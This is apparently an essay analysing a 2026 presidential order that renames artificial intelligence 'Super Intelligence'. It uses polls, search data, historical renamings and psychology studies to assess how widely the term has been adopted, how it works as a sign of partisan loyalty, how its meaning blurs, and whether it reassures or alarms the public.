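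| The word raises alarm | People who hear the new name worry more than people who hear the old one | Frightening news in the same weeks |
| The choice of term becomes a sign of loyalty | Speakers choose the term that suits their party or their audience | Federal staff following an instruction |

The new name could reassure some people and alarm others. If it calms one person in ten and frightens another one in ten, average worry may not change, and a poll that reports only the average would show neither effect.

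### Which side the name takes

Jason Blazakis, a former State Department counterterrorism official who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks Trump joined an existing debate about whether AI leads to utopia or dystopia when he made "superintelligence" its official name. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), he divides Silicon Valley into two broad schools, one that associates the word with abundance and one that associates it with doomsday. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called AI a "universal problem solver", expect superintelligence to bring great advances in science and prosperity. Peter Thiel holds a more qualified version of this view. The other school, for which Blazakis cites Yudkowsky and Soares, fears that people will build something they can't control.

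Trump is almost certainly on the optimistic side of this debate. The order's preamble, as Hendrix quotes it, credits the technology with "limitless opportunities" for Americans. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the term "reflects the full promise and opportunities of this technology" (Kimmins, 2026, *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*).

But both schools assume that superintelligence is still to come, and disagree about what will happen when it arrives. The order drops that assumption. Trump has adopted the optimists' tone but not their forecast, announcing that the era of superintelligence has begun although neither the abundance nor the catastrophe has arrived. Blazakis's schools also overlap more than his summary suggests, since Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction while running companies that hope to build superintelligence.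 An official name that sounds optimistic doesn't force people in that position to choose between the two schools.

### Who has adopted the name

Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan doubts that Trump can change the language at all. In *Donald Trump’s rebranding of AI is doomed from the start*, Linehan (2026) argues that rebranding campaigns "will always come second to how people actually choose to speak". New York offers some support for this view, since the city renamed Sixth Avenue the Avenue of the Americas in 1945 and New Yorkers still call it Sixth Avenue.

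Early polling and search data support him too. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports a YouGov poll from the week of the signing, in which 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Trump's own poll on Truth Social had not offered the old name. Two months later, Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, found that "artificial intelligence" led "super intelligence" in all 50 states over a month of Google searches (Charles, 2026, *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*). Searches are a rough measure, because people type what they are used to and someone who types "super intelligence" may be looking for Bostrom's concept.

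Even Republican politicians mostly don't use the new name. The Washington Post counted the terms in their social media posts about AI and found the new one in only one post in 12. Kimmins says the count covers posts since the order, while EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026) refers to a recent sample. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas still said "AI" on his podcast in November. Kash Patel, the FBI director, used both terms in one post, which praised an "AI working group" and a 605% rise in the bureau's use of "super intelligence". He explained that he was using the group's original name.

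Federal agencies, whose staff are under orders to use the new name, have gone furthest in adopting it. Hendrix reports that after the UN speech, a State Department official told American diplomats to replace every reference to artificial intelligence in their documents and to say "SI" in all remarks. At a set of panel discussions, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said "SI" about 25 times while the other participants said "AI" 141 times, by the Post's count.

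Linehan's "always" is too strong, though. In 1930 the Turkish government asked foreigners to write "Istanbul", its post office stopped delivering letters addressed to Constantinople, and the new name stuck. Governments can impose a word if they control something people need, and Trump controls a good deal that companies need. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the SEC could define the terms and then argue that listed companies using other words are misleading investors, or open inquiries into those that don't adopt the new language. A court might stop either plan, but cautious companies might change the wording of their annual reports long before then.

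Broadcasters need less from the SEC. The day after Trump's post about Shannon Bream, she went on the air and said "AI" repeatedly.

Low uptake limits some of the four effects more than others. The term can't become a badge of loyalty if hardly anyone uses it. But people only need to see or hear the name to be reassured or alarmed by it, and someone who never says "Super Intelligence" may still read it at the top of a government website.

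### A sign of loyalty

Executives use the term in front of some audiences and drop it in front of others, which is the best evidence that it works as a sign of loyalty. M. G. Siegler, a technology columnist, calls it a "litmus test of fealty" to Trump. Siegler argues in *SIgh* (2026) that the heads of large companies have little choice but to use it, because a president who feels slighted can hurt their businesses and therefore their shareholders. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, even renamed a product line from "AIforce" to "SIforce".

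Some company representatives told Lawler anonymously that their firms supported the change and would use "SI" with the president and in federal work. Others didn't expect it to catch on anywhere else. At the White House, Jensen Huang once said "AI" by mistake and promised, "I am going to get good at this." He also compared the phrase "artificial intelligence" to calling a car a "fake horse". But when he appeared before congressional committees at the start of December, he said "AI" 17 times and never said "SI", according to EconoTimes. This suggests that accuracy was not his reason for using the new name.

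One of Lawler's sources compared the change to the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America, which Trump ordered in January 2025. The same politicians received the two names very differently. More than seven in ten Americans opposed renaming the Gulf, according to Egypt Independent, yet almost all Republican politicians used the new name, according to Kimmins, as did many oil executives. In February 2025, the White House shut Associated Press reporters out of some events because the agency kept "Gulf of Mexico" as its main name for the Gulf.

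"Super Intelligence" should have done about as well as the gulf's new name if loyalty alone determined which word politicians used. Part of the gap probably comes from who was talking and why. A senator from Ohio has little reason to mention the gulf except to cheer the new name, but may mention AI several times a week in connection with jobs, schools or data centres, and old habits matter more for a word in daily use. Maps also helped the gulf's new name, since American mapmakers tend to follow the government's official register of place names, and no such register exists for technologies.

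At current usage levels, "SI" indicates a politician's party much more strongly than "AI" does. Suppose that 8% of Republican politicians' posts use the new term, roughly the Post's figure, and that 0.1% of Democrats' posts do, which is an invented number. A Republican's post would then be 80 times as likely as a Democrat's to say "SI". Readers could infer almost nothing about party from "AI", because 92% of Republicans' posts and 99.9% of Democrats' would use it. Gavin Newsom and Ted Lieu publicly refused the new name, but a Democrat who simply keeps saying "AI" isn't making a statement, contrary to what Trump implied in his post about "THE ENEMY!"

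The worry is that people will come to associate the word with one party's view of the danger. Politicians had begun to divide over that danger before the order existed, but the new name could harden the division. On 20 September, Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, described Democrats as marching "in lockstep" behind AI company leaders who wanted regulation. Republicans were split. More than a dozen of their lawmakers said they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026), while others dismissed the warnings as a money grab (Raw Story, *'I'm not buying it'*, 2026).

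Climate change shows how that might happen. In 2011 the psychologists Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz published an experiment in which 2,267 American adults answered one of two versions of a question about whether the phenomenon was real. Among Republicans, 60% said it was when the question called it "climate change", but only 44% did when it was called "global warming". About 87% of Democrats said it was real with either term. The two versions also described the temperature differently ("changing" or "going up"), so the name may not explain the whole gap. Even so, "global warming" evidently reminded Republicans of an argument they associated with the other side.

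"Global warming" had gathered those associations over two decades, while "superintelligence" has had about two months to do so. The term's supporters in Congress include Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants the government to be ready for superintelligence and whose bill defines the word in the older sense. A partisan split over the word itself is still conjecture.

### Does the word still mark a threshold?

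Companies and agencies now use "superintelligence" for things that already exist. Lawler reports that Huang calls data centres "superintelligence factories". In October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published a 500-word blog post about protection against frontier models. By Siegler's count, he used "Super Intelligence" four times, including once in the title, and never used "AI".

The federal centre that tests frontier models has also changed its name, for the second time in about a year and a half. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration dropped "Safety" and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If its staff ever need to warn the public that a model is close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, they will have to do so under a name that already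 applies the word to every model they have tested.

Spelling doesn't reliably distinguish the two meanings. Lawler and Talking Points Memo both sometimes write the government's term as one word, so a reader who sees "superintelligence" in a headline can't tell whether the article is about Trump's label or Bostrom's concept.

People who work on the risk still use the older meaning. METR and Zvi Mowshowitz both continued to call current systems "AI" in their autumn reports on how quickly the technology is improving. The AI Futures Project forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", a phrase that names the ability in question and would keep its meaning however the word "superintelligence" changed. When the Riemann hypothesis was settled in November, Eliezer Yudkowsky talked about "dangerously advanced AI". Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had already put the word "artificial" in the title of their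 bill. These examples suggest that the order gave safety researchers little reason to change how they write, though they do not amount to an organised response.

People who keep using the word in its older sense now risk being misunderstood unless they explain it. Blazakis explains early in his article what superintelligence means, because a reader who had followed only the news might think it meant chatbots. A campaigner with 30 seconds on television may not have time to do that. Siegler predicts that people might well say "Super Intelligence" in 2030, but to mean something beyond human intelligence, as they did before Trump, rather than as a replacement for "AI".

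A term like "superintelligence" can become less clear even without a president's intervention, as "AGI" recently did. Researchers popularised "AGI" in the 2000s to distinguish machines with broad, human-like ability from programs that did one thing. As companies got closer to building such machines, or wanted to seem closer, they stretched the term's meaning in different ways. By October 2024 Amodei was writing "powerful AI" instead because he disliked the term, and in August 2025 Altman told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term".

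The vagueness of "AGI" caused practical trouble. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that it had. Chen and his colleagues argued in *Nature* that human-level intelligence had arrived, while others forecast it for the 2030s, and much of that disagreement was about what the term meant.

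But "AGI" lost its precise meaning gradually, mostly because of how specialists used it. Each new usage came from someone with relevant expertise and a plausible reason for it, so it was hard to say that any one of them was wrong. Trump introduced his usage on a specific date, so someone who reads that a credit-scoring program is "Super Intelligence" can attribute the label to him, much as a Mexican reader knows why an American map says "Gulf of America". That may make the older sense easier to preserve, and a later president could quickly revoke the order. Meta's and Microsoft's looser definitions may do more lasting damage because nobody can revoke them.

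The meaning of "superintelligence" has therefore blurred in federal and corporate language, but there is little sign of this so far among people who argue about the risk. How the general public now understands the word is unknown.

### Reassurance or alarm

Enten thinks the name could backfire on Trump. He said on CNN that Americans are afraid of AI becoming "super intelligent", by which he meant surpassing human intelligence. He cited a September poll by CNN and the research firm SSRS in which 88% of Americans said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. Calling current AI "superintelligence" implies that this has already happened, so the name might be a poor choice for calming people.

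Other polls have found similar public attitudes. The Future of Life Institute released a survey with its October 2025 statement. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey reached 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban and chose the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which don't campaign for a ban, had a similar result. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that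 64% of respondents held that view.

These polls measure fear of superintelligence itself, but Enten's argument is about the name. A person can fear a machine that outthinks everyone and still not be alarmed by a government press release about "Super Intelligence for science". The CNN question described the idea in plain words, so the answers would probably have been much the same if Trump had never given his speech. Trump himself has at least started to notice the term's alarming sense, saying on 4 December that the technology might at times be "too super".

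The reassuring effect needs people to take two steps. They have to believe that superintelligence is already here, and they have to judge it by the systems they know. Someone whose phone helps with a cover letter might reason like this:

1. My phone runs Super Intelligence.
2. It has never done me any harm.
3. So people who warn about superintelligence are exaggerating.

The argument fails because the word changes meaning between the first line and the third. This mistake is easy to make because the same word is used for both senses. A frightened person can make it in the other direction, by hearing that the government has Super Intelligence and concluding that it has built the machine Geoffrey Hinton warns about.

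Before the order, many Americans were partway to believing that superintelligence exists. In an earlier YouGov poll, 30% said AI is better at thinking than the average college professor, and 29% said the professor is better. Outthinking an average professor is a much lower bar than outperforming the best expert in every field. But if a poll next year finds that a third of Americans think superintelligence exists, pollsters can't attribute that to the new name alone.

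A name can mislead people about what a machine does. In 2019 Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five real driver-assistance systems, giving them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No other name got more than 33%, including "Super Cruise", the only system of the five designed for hands-free driving. "Autopilot" wrongly implied that the car could drive itself, whereas "super" is only general praise. People may treat "Super Intelligence" as praise too, and discount it as they discount the "super" in "supermarket".

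Results from studies of AI terminology are mixed. In Langer and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the term used for a decision system affected how much people trusted it. In 2024, Nanna Inie and colleagues gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human terms and some in plain technical ones. Overall, the human terms made no difference to trust, and the kind of product mattered more.

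A 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues bears more directly on whether people find a powerful system comforting or threatening. They told 310 people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none before letting them talk to it. Afterwards, 88% of those told it was caring believed what they had been told, compared with only 44% of those told it was manipulative. The chatbot was pleasant to talk to, which probably influenced people more than the warning did. If the same holds for AI in general, daily use of helpful products would reassure people more than alarm them, whatever the government calls the products. But the experiment varied only the description of the chatbot's motives, and none of these studies used the words "Super Intelligence".

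Polls over time could help to fill the gap. Jones (2024), a sociologist at Stony Brook University, built an automated system that asks American adults every day whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026 it had collected 8,551 responses over 766 days, or about 11 a day. Two months on either side of the order would give roughly 680 people in each period. Treating support as a yes-or-no answer near 50%, the margin of error on the change is

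1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 680) ≈ 5.3 percentage points

so the tracker would miss a small shift. It also couldn't say what caused a large one, because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing and an AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

A randomised experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could give half of their participants a news story about a new tutoring program that calls it "AI", and the other half the same story with "Super Intelligence". Everyone would then answer the same questions about whether machines that outthink every human already exist, how worried they are about such machines, and whether the law should forbid them. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of d between the groups, each group needs about

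n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the share who would give a particular answer anyway. For an even split and a difference of five points, that is 1,600 people per group, which is within the means of an ordinary polling firm. If the second group were more likely to think such machines exist and less worried about them, the name would be reassuring people in the way safety researchers have reason to fear. If its members were more worried, Enten would be right and the White House would have chosen badly for its own purposes. Until someone runs a test like this, reassurance and alarm are both guesses.
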